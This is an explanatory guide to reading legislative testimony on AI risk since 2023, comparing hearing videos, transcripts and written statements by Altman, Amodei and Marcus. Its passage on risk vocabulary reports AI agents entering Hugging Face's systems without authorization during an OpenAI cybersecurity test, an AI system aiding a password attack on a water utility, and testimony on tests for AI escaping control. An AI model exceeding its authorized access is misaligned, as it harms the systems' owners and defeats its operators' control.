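# Testimony to legislatures on AI risk since 2023: how to read the recordings as evidence

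## What legislative testimony is, and the main sessions on AI risk since 2023

Legislative testimony is evidence that people outside a legislature give its members, in writing or in person, when they are studying a subject or working on a law. Since 2023, committees in Washington and London have heard much testimony on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause very large disasters. The witnesses include heads of the companies that build the most capable systems, people who quit those companies, and academic researchers. The European Parliament debated the same risks while writing the EU's AI Act, but the speakers were its own members.

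Most of these sessions are on public video, but the video shows only the middle of a longer process that produces documents both before and after the session. The rules of procedure also determine who speaks, for how long and under what penalty for lying, so a viewer who doesn't know them can easily misread what happens on screen.

### How a US Senate hearing runs

The Congressional Research Service (2026), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, advises Senate staff to choose hearing witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders". Senate committees can subpoena people who refuse to come, but they normally invite witnesses, and some decline. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, invited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), to a hearing on Wednesday 30 September 2026. Altman declined, according to Roll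 Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before. A panel therefore consists of the people the committee wanted and could get, so the balance of views on it is weak evidence about the balance of views in the field.

Each witness then files written testimony, which the official volume of the hearing later calls the prepared statement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), nearly all committees require it at least one day before the hearing, and many ask for it one to three days before. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) can waive the deadline, for example when a witness has had little notice. Because committees seldom limit its length, written testimony is the one place where a witness can lay out a whole argument, with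 references and qualifications. It is also usually easy to get. For a hearing on 25 July 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) has a download link beside every witness's name.

Senators make opening remarks, the chair introduces the panel, and the witnesses may take an oath. Most Senate committees rarely ask for an oath at hearings about possible legislation; it is more common when a committee is investigating something or considering a nominee. The Judiciary Committee is an exception. Opening the hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, described swearing in witnesses as the committee's custom (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He used the "whole truth" formula again in September 2024 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). Hawley's 2026 panel also took an oath, although his subcommittee belongs to a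 different committee. A witness who knowingly lies under oath can be charged with perjury, but this doesn't apply to an honest forecast that turns out wrong, and much of the testimony on AI risk consists of forecasts.

The opening statement comes next and lasts about five minutes. It is normally a shortened version of the written testimony, sometimes drastically so. In the printed record of May 2023, Altman's opening statement begins on page 6 and the next witness begins on page 7, while Altman's prepared statement runs from page 58 to page 70. Chairs expect this difference. In September 2024 Blumenthal remarked that the witnesses had abbreviated their remarks and put their full texts into the record. Some witnesses make the two versions easy to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, appeared before Hawley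 in 2026. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of his five-minute talk on one page, with links to the full written testimony and the video.

Senators then ask questions, commonly alternating between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival and chairs often let people speak out of turn. Several committees limit each senator's time, in some cases to five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a chance to ask questions. The limit generally includes the time spent on answers, which favours short answers and gives senators a reason to interrupt long ones. Committee staff often draft the questions. The Congressional Research Service lists building a public record among the purposes of questioning, so a senator may well ask a question both sides can already answer in order to have the witness say the answer aloud.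 Hearings in the House of Representatives follow much the same order.

After the session, senators can send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. These are easy to overlook because the video doesn't mention them. In May 2023, Altman received such questions from four senators, the scientist Gary Marcus from three, and Christina Montgomery of IBM from two. One of the four senators who sent questions to Altman was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is not on the list of senators present, so anyone relying on the video would conclude that he took no part.

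The committee usually publishes the transcript, the written testimony, the later answers, and anything else senators chose to submit together as the printed record. The volume for May 2023 includes letters from trade groups, advocacy groups and one member of a Google employees' union, as well as a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. No senator questioned the people who wrote these documents at the hearing. Inclusion in the volume shows only that someone submitted a document, which is a much lower standard than having testified.

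### London and Strasbourg

A select committee of the UK Parliament works mainly by inquiry. Its members, who come from several parties, pick a topic, usually invite written evidence from anyone who wants to send it, question selected witnesses, and publish a report to which the government should reply within two months. Oral evidence, Parliament's term for what witnesses say in person, usually starts with questions. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) rules out slides and presentations and says that opening statements are the exception; the House of Lords (2018) permits one of under two minutes. Commons committees can take evidence on oath but rarely do. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House whether or not the witness is under oath. Staff brief the members and sometimes suggest questions, as they do in Washington. The UK Parliament's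 *Witnesses and oral evidence* tells members to use questions to draw out evidence and to save their own views for the report, an approach few US senators follow. Witnesses may know roughly what they will be asked. In September 2026, three weeks before the session, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included sample questions for the four companies. The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks after the session.

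A plenary debate of the European Parliament can only loosely be called testimony, because no outside witness gives evidence. All members may attend, and the speakers are members and representatives of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and of the Council, where national governments sit. Europeana's *The Hemicycle* explains that the political groups share the speaking time according to their size, and that a member can hold up a blue card to put a question to a colleague. The European Parliament's *How to follow Parliament's work* notes that the video comes with interpretation into every official EU language, so someone watching in English will often hear an interpreter's wording. The official verbatim report gives each speech in its original language, according to the European Parliament's *Debates and Video*. These debates are good evidence of what lawmakers were prepared to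 say in public, but they don't show how lawmakers treat an expert who disagrees with them.

### The vocabulary of risk

Speakers in all three places use the word "risk" loosely. It helps to keep the size of a harm apart from its cause.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. A man-made disease that killed several hundred million people would be a catastrophe even if humanity later recovered. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people lived on but could never govern themselves again. Existential disasters are a minority of imaginable catastrophes.

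AI risks can be divided by cause into misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against human intentions and cannot be corrected. The usual example since July 2026 is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, entered its systems without authorization while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity test.

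Neither incident was close to catastrophic, but they illustrate the causes at a small scale. The Hugging Face case fits its definition only partly, because although the agents acted against the intentions of the people running them, people found out and an outside group investigated. The dispute is over whether more capable systems would also escape correction.

Official documents don't always separate these terms so clearly. *Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists misuse, loss of control and cyber-attacks side by side, although either of the first two can lead to a cyber-attack, as Monterrey and Hugging Face show. It helps to check whether a speaker means misuse or loss of control, because the remedies differ. Keeping criminals from using a powerful model does little to stop a model from ignoring its own developer.

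### The main sessions

The table below covers the sessions that matter most for AI risk. Two of the American sessions, both from 2025, were officially about competition with China or US computing capacity, but AI risk also came up. The witness lists for the London sessions come from the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), and the programme in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first two are the same committee, which changed its name.

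| Date | Body | Witnesses | Subject or title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | House of Commons, Science and Technology Committee | Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen (University of Oxford); Katherine Holden (techUK, a trade body); Manish Patel (Jiva.ai, an AI company) | Governance of artificial intelligence |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Sam Altman (OpenAI); Christina Montgomery (IBM); Gary Marcus (New York University) | "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" |
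| 13 June 2023 | European Parliament, plenary | None; a debate among members | Parliament's position on the draft AI Act |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, same subcommittee | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley); Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute); Dario Amodei (Anthropic, an AI developer) | "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation" |
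| 8 November 2023 | House of Commons, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Matt Clifford (the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit); Emran Mian (science and technology department) | Governance of artificial intelligence, a week after the summit |
| 12 March 2024 | European Parliament, plenary | None; a debate among members | Final text of the AI Act |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee, same subcommittee | Helen Toner (Georgetown University, formerly on OpenAI's board); Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google); William Saunders (formerly OpenAI); David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley, formerly Meta) | "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" |
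| 8 May 2025 | Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Sam Altman (OpenAI); Lisa Su (AMD, a chip maker); Michael Intrator (CoreWeave, a cloud computing firm); Brad Smith (Microsoft) | US computing capacity and the "AI race" |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark (Anthropic); Mark Beall (AI Policy Network, an advocacy group); Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank) | AI competition with China |
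| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census | Chris Painter (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models); Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research, also an evaluator); Paul Ohm (Georgetown University); Kurt Gaudette (Dragos, an industrial security firm); Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" |
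| 13 October 2026 | House of Commons, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Daniel Kokotajlo; Aengus Lynch (AI researcher); Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards); Geoffrey Irving (Resolution); policy heads from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; the director of the AI Security Institute, the UK's state testing body, and two senior officials | AI adoption, safety and governance |

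The list is far from complete. It leaves out local bodies such as the New York City Council, whose hearing of 5 October 2026 is covered in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also heard two professors on the subject, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy. Private briefings are left out because the public has no recording to check. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports plans for one on 16 September 2026, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers.

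Some people appear in more than one session. Altman testified in 2023 and 2025, Kokotajlo testified in Washington and London within two weeks, and Hawley sat on the panel of senators in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Comparing what one person said on different occasions is often more informative than comparing two different people.

Three questions apply to every session here that has witnesses. What did the witness cut from the written testimony to fit five minutes of speech? Lack of time explains much of the cutting, but not why one step of an argument went and another stayed. What did the lawmakers already believe, judging by their questions, which staff may have written? Where do the spoken and written testimony differ on a point that appears in both, for instance when a witness states a danger flatly aloud but hedges it on paper?

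## Finding a reliable text of what was said

Comparing a witness's spoken and written words only works if both texts are accurate. A US hearing usually produces several texts, which come out over a year or more. The witnesses at the hearing of 16 May 2023 filed written testimony beforehand. The video and a rush transcript, which is unofficial and uncorrected, appeared on the day. Marcus answered the senators' written questions on 13 June and Altman on 22 June. The printed record, which libraries file as S. Hrg. 118-037, followed in 2024.

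### What each version is good for

The video is the best evidence of what was said, who said it and who was talking over whom. Its weaknesses are mostly practical, because it is slow to search and includes none of the papers. But it can also mislead. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches. Anyone who watches only those few seconds will hear what sounds like Blumenthal speaking. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record marks the passage with a bracketed note about AI-generated audio, but the rush transcript only puts it in quotation marks under his name.

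A rush transcript is most useful as an index to the video. Hendrix posted one at Tech Policy Press, a technology policy site, on the day of the hearing, with a warning to check quotations against the video. Quotations do need checking. Where Marcus complained that OpenAI had strayed from its founding purpose, the printed record has "Missions drift" but the rush transcript has "Emissions drift". The rush transcript also turns Montgomery's remark that the EU's AI Act will outlaw some uses of AI in the EU into a remark about the UK. The transcript of the July 2023 hearing, which Hendrix published four days after the event as "lightly edited", has "human extension" for Blumenthal's "human extinction" and twice has "philanthropic" for Anthropic. A human reader will spot these errors at once, but a word search will not, so someone using one to count how often senators said "extinction" would get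 too low a number.

Written testimony is the version to use for the structure of an argument, but it does not show that any senator heard or read it. Its date can also mislead. OpenAI's copy of Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) is marked "Submitted: June 22, 2023", more than five weeks after the hearing, possibly because Altman's answers to the senators' written questions bear the same date. A reader who saw only that copy could conclude that Altman wrote the testimony after hearing the questions, so the committee's copy is safer.

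Answers to questions for the record show what witnesses will commit to when they have weeks to think and colleagues to consult, but senators cannot interrupt them. The answers can also arrive late. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Meta's answers are dated 12 January 2024, almost four months after the hearing of 19 September 2023. Some hearing volumes contain no such answers. The contents list for the July 2023 hearing shows no written questions to Russell, Bengio or Amodei.

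The printed record takes some effort to navigate. In the May 2023 volume, the hearing takes up 56 pages, while the Center for AI and Digital Policy's report fills pages 190 to 1455. The plain-text version online replaces each prepared statement with a bracketed note that it "appears as a submission for the record", so the reader has to look in the PDF, from page 58. Readers who use only the plain text miss a lot. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's PDF for July 2023, the prepared statements run from page 40 to page 80, slightly longer than the hearing, and Russell's alone takes 21 pages.

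In the U.S. Senate record of Altman's May 2025 appearance before the Commerce Committee, each prepared statement comes directly after the spoken one, and the written answers are in an appendix. A reader could therefore quote a sentence from Altman's prepared statement as if he had said it aloud.

A workable rule is to quote spoken words from the printed record, and to check the video when the point depends on a number, a name, who was speaking, or a single word such as "not". If the two disagree, writers should follow the video and say so. Until the printed record comes out, they can use the rush transcript to find the passage and transcribe it from the video. They should quote written testimony and written answers from the committee's copies and label them as written, so that "Altman told the Senate" refers only to what he said in the room.

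### One exchange in two transcripts

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, questioned Altman in May 2023 about an agency that would license AI tools. The two men often spoke at once, which makes the exchange a good test of a transcript. The table compares versions of about a minute of it.

| Rush transcript | Printed record | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Graham addresses "Mr. Alman" | "Mr. Altman" | A search for the name misses the question |
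| Altman says users "enjoyed" the product | They "enjoy" it | Tense only |
| Altman mentions the downsides and adds "what is the tool" | Graham interrupts with "But it's a tool" | Graham's objection becomes a meaningless phrase of Altman's |
| Altman says "Okay" | Graham says it | The speaker |
| Graham says "If you think it'll be, yeah" | Graham says "If you build it" and Altman cuts in with "We think it'll be" | Two speakers merge into one |
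| People "ensue" the makers of a faulty ladder | They "can sue" them | The point about liability |
| An agency "issues and a license" | It "issues them a license" | Grammar only |
| A stray "Yes" in the middle of Graham's sentence | Altman says "Yes" | Altman's agreement that an agency should be able to revoke licences |
| Altman says this is part of what an agency "can do now" | Altman stops at "can do", and Graham starts his next question with "Now" | Altman seems to describe an agency that already exists |

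Most of these differences are harmless, but the last two affect what Altman agreed to and whether he was talking about the present. The printed version makes better sense in every row, which is a good reason to prefer it but not proof that it is right.

The printed text also changes "Yeah" to "Yes" and drops many of the repeated words people use to stall, so anyone interested in whether a witness hesitated needs the video. It leaves out the words of the oath and notes only that the witnesses were sworn in, while the rush transcript has the full oath.

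### Mistakes in the official text

Some oddities in the printed record accurately reproduce what was said, while others are errors. Blumenthal introduced Altman by saying that Altman had run the startup accelerator Y Combinator from "1914--I'm sorry, 2014", and the printed record keeps the slip. When Hawley asked about AI helping organizations to influence voters, the printed record has "organizations into these fine-tune strategies". The rush transcript has "organizations, entities", which is almost certainly what he said.

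A third kind of error can be classified only by checking the video. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record for July 2023 (S. Hrg. 118-108), Blumenthal introduces Bengio as the founder of "Milo", although the contents list and headings of the same volume have the correct name, Mila. Perhaps the senator misspoke and the reporter kept the mistake, as with 1914, or perhaps the reporter misheard. Hendrix has "Mila", but a transcriber who knows the institute might correct the name without thinking. The error in the name is harmless, but the same doubt about whether a witness said "can" or "can't" would matter a great deal.

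An accurate transcript can also contain an inaccurate quotation. In July, Bengio quoted Altman as having told the senators in May that if this technology goes wrong, "it could go terribly wrong". In the May record, Altman's words are "it can go quite wrong". The rush transcripts agree with the printed text of both hearings, so "terribly" is Bengio's word, and Altman is best quoted from the May record.

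### What Altman and Marcus added in writing

At the May hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed, among other things, specific tests that a model must pass before release, and said OpenAI could send a long list of dangerous capabilities worth testing for. Kennedy asked him to send it, and afterwards put the request in writing. In Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023), the reply has two parts. For the dangerous capabilities, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, a document in which OpenAI had described the model's risks and how it tested for them. (The printed record's contents list puts the attachment under Durbin's questions, so a reader looking under Kennedy's name will miss it.)

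Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests a model must pass. Altman sent a description of how OpenAI decides. A safety board reviews models that are likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, while small changes to existing models get only some of the tests. OpenAI sometimes sets a numerical target, such as the percentage of outputs in a risk category that the model should refuse. At other times it judges whether its understanding of the risks has "converged" on a stable point it considers safe enough.

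Altman recommended pass-or-fail tests to Congress, but five weeks later he did not produce a list of such tests that OpenAI itself used. This did not contradict his testimony, because he had proposed the tests as a future rule. However, someone who watched only the video could easily think the list already existed.

Altman's written answers on licensing are narrower than his best-known answer at the hearing. When Graham asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence, Altman said yes. In writing, he supports registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. He leaves open how to define them. The written version is the better guide to his position, because he also told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, at the hearing that licensing was not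 meant for what models could do at the time. He sent the same five paragraphs to Kennedy and Durbin, so they count as one statement.

Altman added the most about liability. When asked about it aloud, he said he didn't yet know the right answer. In writing, he suggested dividing responsibility among AI developers, companies that build on their services, and users, according to what each controls. He also warned that strict liability could lead companies to restrict their products heavily.

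The volume also has gaps. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman whether he favoured a body like SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians, and told him to get back to her. She sent no written questions, and the volume lists no answer to her, though he may have replied privately.

Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, went furthest on copyright. He wanted AI developers to use copyrighted work only if its owners opt in. After perhaps three years, systems that cannot identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to such work. He also gave details of the drug-style approval scheme he had outlined in his spoken testimony. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Before a large release, the company would have to make a case that the system is safe, and outside experts could demand more data. Asked about teenagers, he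 wrote that he saw no immediate way to guarantee their safety around chatbots.

Searching for a single word can also mislead. In his answers, Marcus uses "license" both for a mark that lets investigators trace harm to a particular AI system and for the permission a developer buys from an artist. Neither is the same as Altman's licence to develop a powerful model.

Neither set of answers mentions extinction. Readers can conclude little from this in Altman's case, because the senators asked him about regulation, testing, copyright, children and liability.

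### Selections and clean-ups

Many people learn about a hearing from quotations that someone else has picked. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post about the May hearing, began as live tweets, and its author says it probably misses a good deal. Including comments, the post is about 11,000 characters long, compared with about 168,000 for the rush transcript. It covers licensing and international rules as well as extinction, but it still gives a poor idea of the hearing as a whole.

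The post quotes Altman eight times, Marcus twice and Montgomery never. It omits five of the first nine senators to ask questions: Hawley, Durbin, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Graham. They asked about manipulating voters, liability for online harm, songwriters' rights, false information about polling places, the survival of local newspapers, and whether an injured person could sue. Only two of the nine, Blumenthal and Kennedy, mentioned a threat to humanity's survival in their questions, and the post quotes both. Montgomery was the witness who told Graham she didn't think a new agency was necessary, so leaving her out makes the panel look more united than it was.

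Cuts can also change the meaning of the text that remains. In the printed record, Altman tells Hirono that licensing should come in as the field heads towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in every area. He interrupts himself to say that "this may take a long time" and that he isn't sure. The post replaces the interruption with an ellipsis and puts the same words after Hirono's reply, as a separate remark. Readers of the post can't see that his doubt about timing was part of his argument for licensing.

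The post also omits what led Altman to describe his worst fears. Blumenthal had asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, and Altman had talked about jobs. He returned to the question only after Marcus pointed out that he hadn't answered it. Without that context, his later answer looks spontaneous. Selections like this are useful for finding passages, but not for judging what a hearing was mainly about.

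Nobody should quote a transcript that a language model has edited. A version of the May hearing on HackerNoon, for example, carries a notice that ChatGPT improved and formatted it. Anyone can see that a garbled phrase like "Emissions drift" is wrong and go to the video, but if a language model has replaced it with a plausible phrase, the reader has no reason to check.

### Meetings without a public text

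Even a perfect transcript covers only what was said in public. At the May hearing, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for coming and for meeting senators, "as you have done privately". Altman also mentioned having spent time with the senators before. A senator's well-informed question may come from one of those earlier conversations, and a witness may leave out part of an explanation because the senator has already heard it.

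Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums for senators, company heads, researchers and advocates, including one on doomsday scenarios. The press and the public could not attend, and there is no public transcript. Schumer's office released written statements from participants. Like written testimony, these are good evidence of what people wanted on record, but they don't show what senators asked or how anyone answered. Participants also talked to reporters afterwards. A detail that two participants with opposing interests both report deserves more trust than one person's account of having won the argument.

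Even less evidence is available for 2026. There is no public recording of Altman's meetings with lawmakers in July. The break-in at Hugging Face happened that month, but the timing alone doesn't establish that they discussed it. After those private meetings, Altman refused to appear at Hawley's public hearing in September. He may have been avoiding the oath, but short notice, which was OpenAI's explanation, would account for the refusal just as well.

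Stan's article only announces the private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for 16 September 2026. It can't be used to confirm that the briefing took place, who came or what anyone said. A careful writer will call the briefing "planned" until a participant or a later report confirms that it happened.

These gaps limit what a researcher can infer from silence. Senators may have heard a particular argument about loss of control even if none of them ever raises it in public. A researcher can say that the argument is missing from the public record, but anyone who claims it persuaded senators in private needs evidence from someone who was there.

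## Comparing spoken statements with written testimony: Altman, Marcus and Amodei

The public record shows what a witness cut from the written testimony for the opening statement, since both texts are public and have the same author, but not what the witness told senators in private. It is harder to tell why the witness made a cut, and for most cuts the evidence only allows a ranking of possible reasons.

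### Lining up the two texts

Start with the written testimony, since it is longer, and break it into claims. A claim here is a statement or recommendation that a reader could accept while rejecting the ones around it. A whole paragraph of examples may amount to one claim, while a single sentence may hold two, such as a forecast and the condition attached to it. Then look for each claim in the whole of the opening statement, because witnesses often change the order. Each claim gets one of five marks:

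- Kept: the witness makes the same point aloud, in whatever words.
- Cut: the point is missing from the opening statement.
- Softened: the spoken version is less certain or less specific, or asks for less.
- Sharpened: the spoken version is more certain or more alarming, or asks for more.
- Added: the point is only in the opening statement.

Points that come up only during questions need a separate note. A witness who leaves something out of the opening statement but says it when a senator asks has still testified to it, and the later mention helps explain why the witness cut it.

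It also helps to know how much of the written testimony the witness had to cut when speaking. The word counts here cover the body text of each statement, including greetings and thanks, but not headings, notes, web addresses or appendices. Contractions, numbers and hyphenated words count as one word each. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke 843 words in July 2023 and filed about 2,550, a spoken-to-written ratio of 0.33.

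For the two May witnesses, the table combines a count of spoken words with the number of pages each prepared statement fills in the printed record. Their figures in the last column are estimates that assume about 425 words per page, as in Amodei's statement.

| Witness | Words spoken | Pages of prepared statement | Words spoken per page | Spoken length as a share of written length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
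| Amodei | 843 | 6 | 140 | 0.33 |
| Marcus | 859 | 7 | 123 | about 0.3 |
| Altman | 680 | 13 | 52 | about 0.12 |

Marcus's true ratio of spoken to written words is probably higher, because he attached an appendix of articles to his statement. Altman's is clearly the lowest of the three, because he filed the most text and spoke the least. His speech was 160 to 180 words shorter than the other two men's, or about a minute of talking.

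With ratios like these, witnesses have to leave most of the detail in their written testimony out of their spoken statements, so a single omission is unremarkable. It is more useful to look for differences between the claims they cut and the ones they kept.

### Amodei in July 2023

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) covers much more than his spoken opening statement. The table compares the main points of the written testimony with the opening statement as printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

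| Written testimony | Opening statement | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Why build AI if it is so dangerous? The benefits are large, adversaries would otherwise control it, and the best protections need powerful AI | The benefits could outweigh the risks | One answer kept, two cut |
| The speed of progress matters most, with growth rates for chips and algorithms | Nothing | Cut |
| Risks are short-term, medium-term or long-term | The same, in one sentence | Kept |
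| A powerful AI without safeguards could pose an existential risk | Models might threaten humanity once they are truly autonomous | Kept, without the term |
| Long-term risks may sound like science fiction and are hard to make policy for | Nothing | Cut |
| Within two to three years AI could help many more people misuse biology, unless safeguards are in place | The same forecast without the condition | Sharpened |
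| Similar misuse may be possible with cyber, chemical and nuclear weapons | There are "many others like it" | Softened |
| AI developers should have to meet strict security standards | The US must secure the supply chain, including models on company servers | Softened |
| New models should have to pass safety tests during development and before release | They should have to pass before any public release, with government experts among the testers | Sharpened on release, cut on development |
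| Tests could measure whether a system can escape control | Nothing | Cut |
| Strict testing might slow AI development substantially | Nothing | Cut |
| The science of testing is immature and needs money | The same | Kept |
| Nothing | The country can rise to the challenge | Added |

Of the material Amodei left out of his spoken statement, the growth rates mattered most to his argument. He wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply power by about 6 to 20 each year. The low rate gives about 30-fold growth over two years, and the high rate gives 8,000-fold growth over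 three.

That calculation supports his forecast about biology. In his speech, Amodei still called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" but didn't say what trend he was extrapolating, so listeners had no number to check. The senators did hear the three factors, because Blumenthal had listed them in his opening remarks, in almost the same words as the written testimony but without the rates.

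Comparing claims is better than searching for words, as Amodei's testimony on existential risk shows. He told the senators that models might threaten humanity, then set this aside to talk about the medium term, because of its "alarming combination of imminence and severity". A search for "existential" would wrongly suggest that he cut the subject, because he never says the word in the printed record of the hearing.

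In his speech, Amodei narrowed his subject because of how severe and imminent the danger was, but he had given a different reason in writing. There he said that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard to approach through policy, and that it might be best to practise on nearer ones. The written testimony has a similar phrase about imminence and severity, but in a passage about which safety tests should come first. Someone who only heard the speech could easily conclude that he thought the long-term risks were milder, which he said in neither version.

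Amodei made the long-term risks sound closer once the questions began. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei said that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". He repeated the point to Hawley during an exchange about chip factories. This was a stronger statement about timing than any in the long-term section of his written testimony.

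The passage on biology is nearly identical in the two versions. Anthropic and outside experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology, and had found that current systems could help a little, unreliably. These were early signs of "risk" in the written testimony but of "danger" in the spoken statement. In the written testimony, more people might gain the technical capability for a large attack, whereas in the spoken statement AI would be "enabling many more actors to carry out" such attacks.

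Amodei also left out a condition when he spoke. The written forecast holds "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". An attentive listener could have inferred this from the spoken version, because he went straight on to describe Anthropic's precautions and ask for government action. He restored the condition near the end of the hearing, when he told Hawley that without restraints on AI systems "we're going to have a really bad time". Anyone checking whether the forecast came true should use the written version, because the condition affects what would count as a failure.

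Amodei became less specific about who should regulate as the day went on. In his written testimony he suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, should oversee testing. In his spoken statement he mentioned only funding NIST. By the end of the hearing he said he was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast.

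The most important passage Amodei cut from his spoken statement was his warning about a slowdown. He had written that strict standards could well bring "a substantial slowdown", and that slower progress might be necessary, though ideally the standards would encourage companies to compete on safety instead. This was his frankest account of the possible drawbacks of his own recommendation, and he never said it aloud, even when Blumenthal asked whether a duty to report AI incidents would inhibit innovation. Amodei replied that many areas involved important trade-offs but that this wasn't one of them, and he didn't name any that did.

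### Altman in May 2023

Altman spent most of his opening statement on OpenAI's structure, how people used its products, and the testing it did before releasing GPT-4, then its newest model. His request for regulation took up about 45 of his 680 words. In one more sentence, he referred the senators to his written testimony on safety requirements, processes for updating them, and global coordination.

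Altman described licensing slightly differently in writing and in speech. In his written testimony, he said that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a crucial capability threshold. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of his speech, he said that the government "might consider" a combination of "licensing and testing requirements", and offered this only as an example.

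Altman made two separate changes. He softened the advice from "should" to "might", and he cut registration, the milder of the two options. He probably left registration out just to save words, since it was back in his written answers five weeks later. Taken alone, the cut would suggest that he had moved towards stricter rules.

The softening didn't last long either. When Kennedy asked for concrete reforms, Altman said "I would form a new agency" to license efforts above a certain scale and to take licences away. His opening statement doesn't mention an agency. Someone who compared only the two prepared texts would therefore miss his explicit support for licensing later in the same session and conclude that he was hesitant about it.

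Neither Altman's speech nor his written testimony mentions extinction. The speech refers to "serious risks" and "potential downsides" without describing any disaster. Unlike Amodei, Altman cut nothing on this subject when he spoke, and comparing the two texts can't reveal something that is missing from both.

Identifying a subject that a witness avoids in both spoken and written testimony requires a third source. Blumenthal supplied one for Altman by quoting him as having said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Adding a column for what a witness has said elsewhere takes more work, but without it a witness who consistently avoids a subject will look more candid than one who raises it in writing and then says less about it aloud.

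### Marcus in May 2023

Marcus used his five minutes quite differently, beginning with persuasion. He said that AI systems would produce convincing lies on an unprecedented scale, that outsiders would use them to influence elections, and that chatbots would shape people's opinions without their noticing. He then moved to unreliability, describing how a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist.

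His third subject was corporate incentives. He quoted OpenAI's founding promise to be free of any need to make money, said the company was now largely beholden to Microsoft, and argued that their competition with Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made safety a lower priority. He did not mention licensing or extinction.

Marcus's most repeated line, "Democracy itself is threatened," is in his speech but not in his prepared statement. Durbin quoted it back to him during questions, alongside Altman's remark that things could go quite wrong, to show how large a task the witnesses were giving Congress. A reader with only the written testimony could not tell where Durbin got the line.

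Marcus almost certainly didn't improvise the line. It also appears in *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, the version of his remarks published by TIME. That version closely matches the speech but lacks one sentence, in which Marcus says he is glad that "Sam" had mentioned evaluating products before release. This suggests that TIME printed his script and that he added the compliment while speaking, although an editor might have cut it from a transcript.

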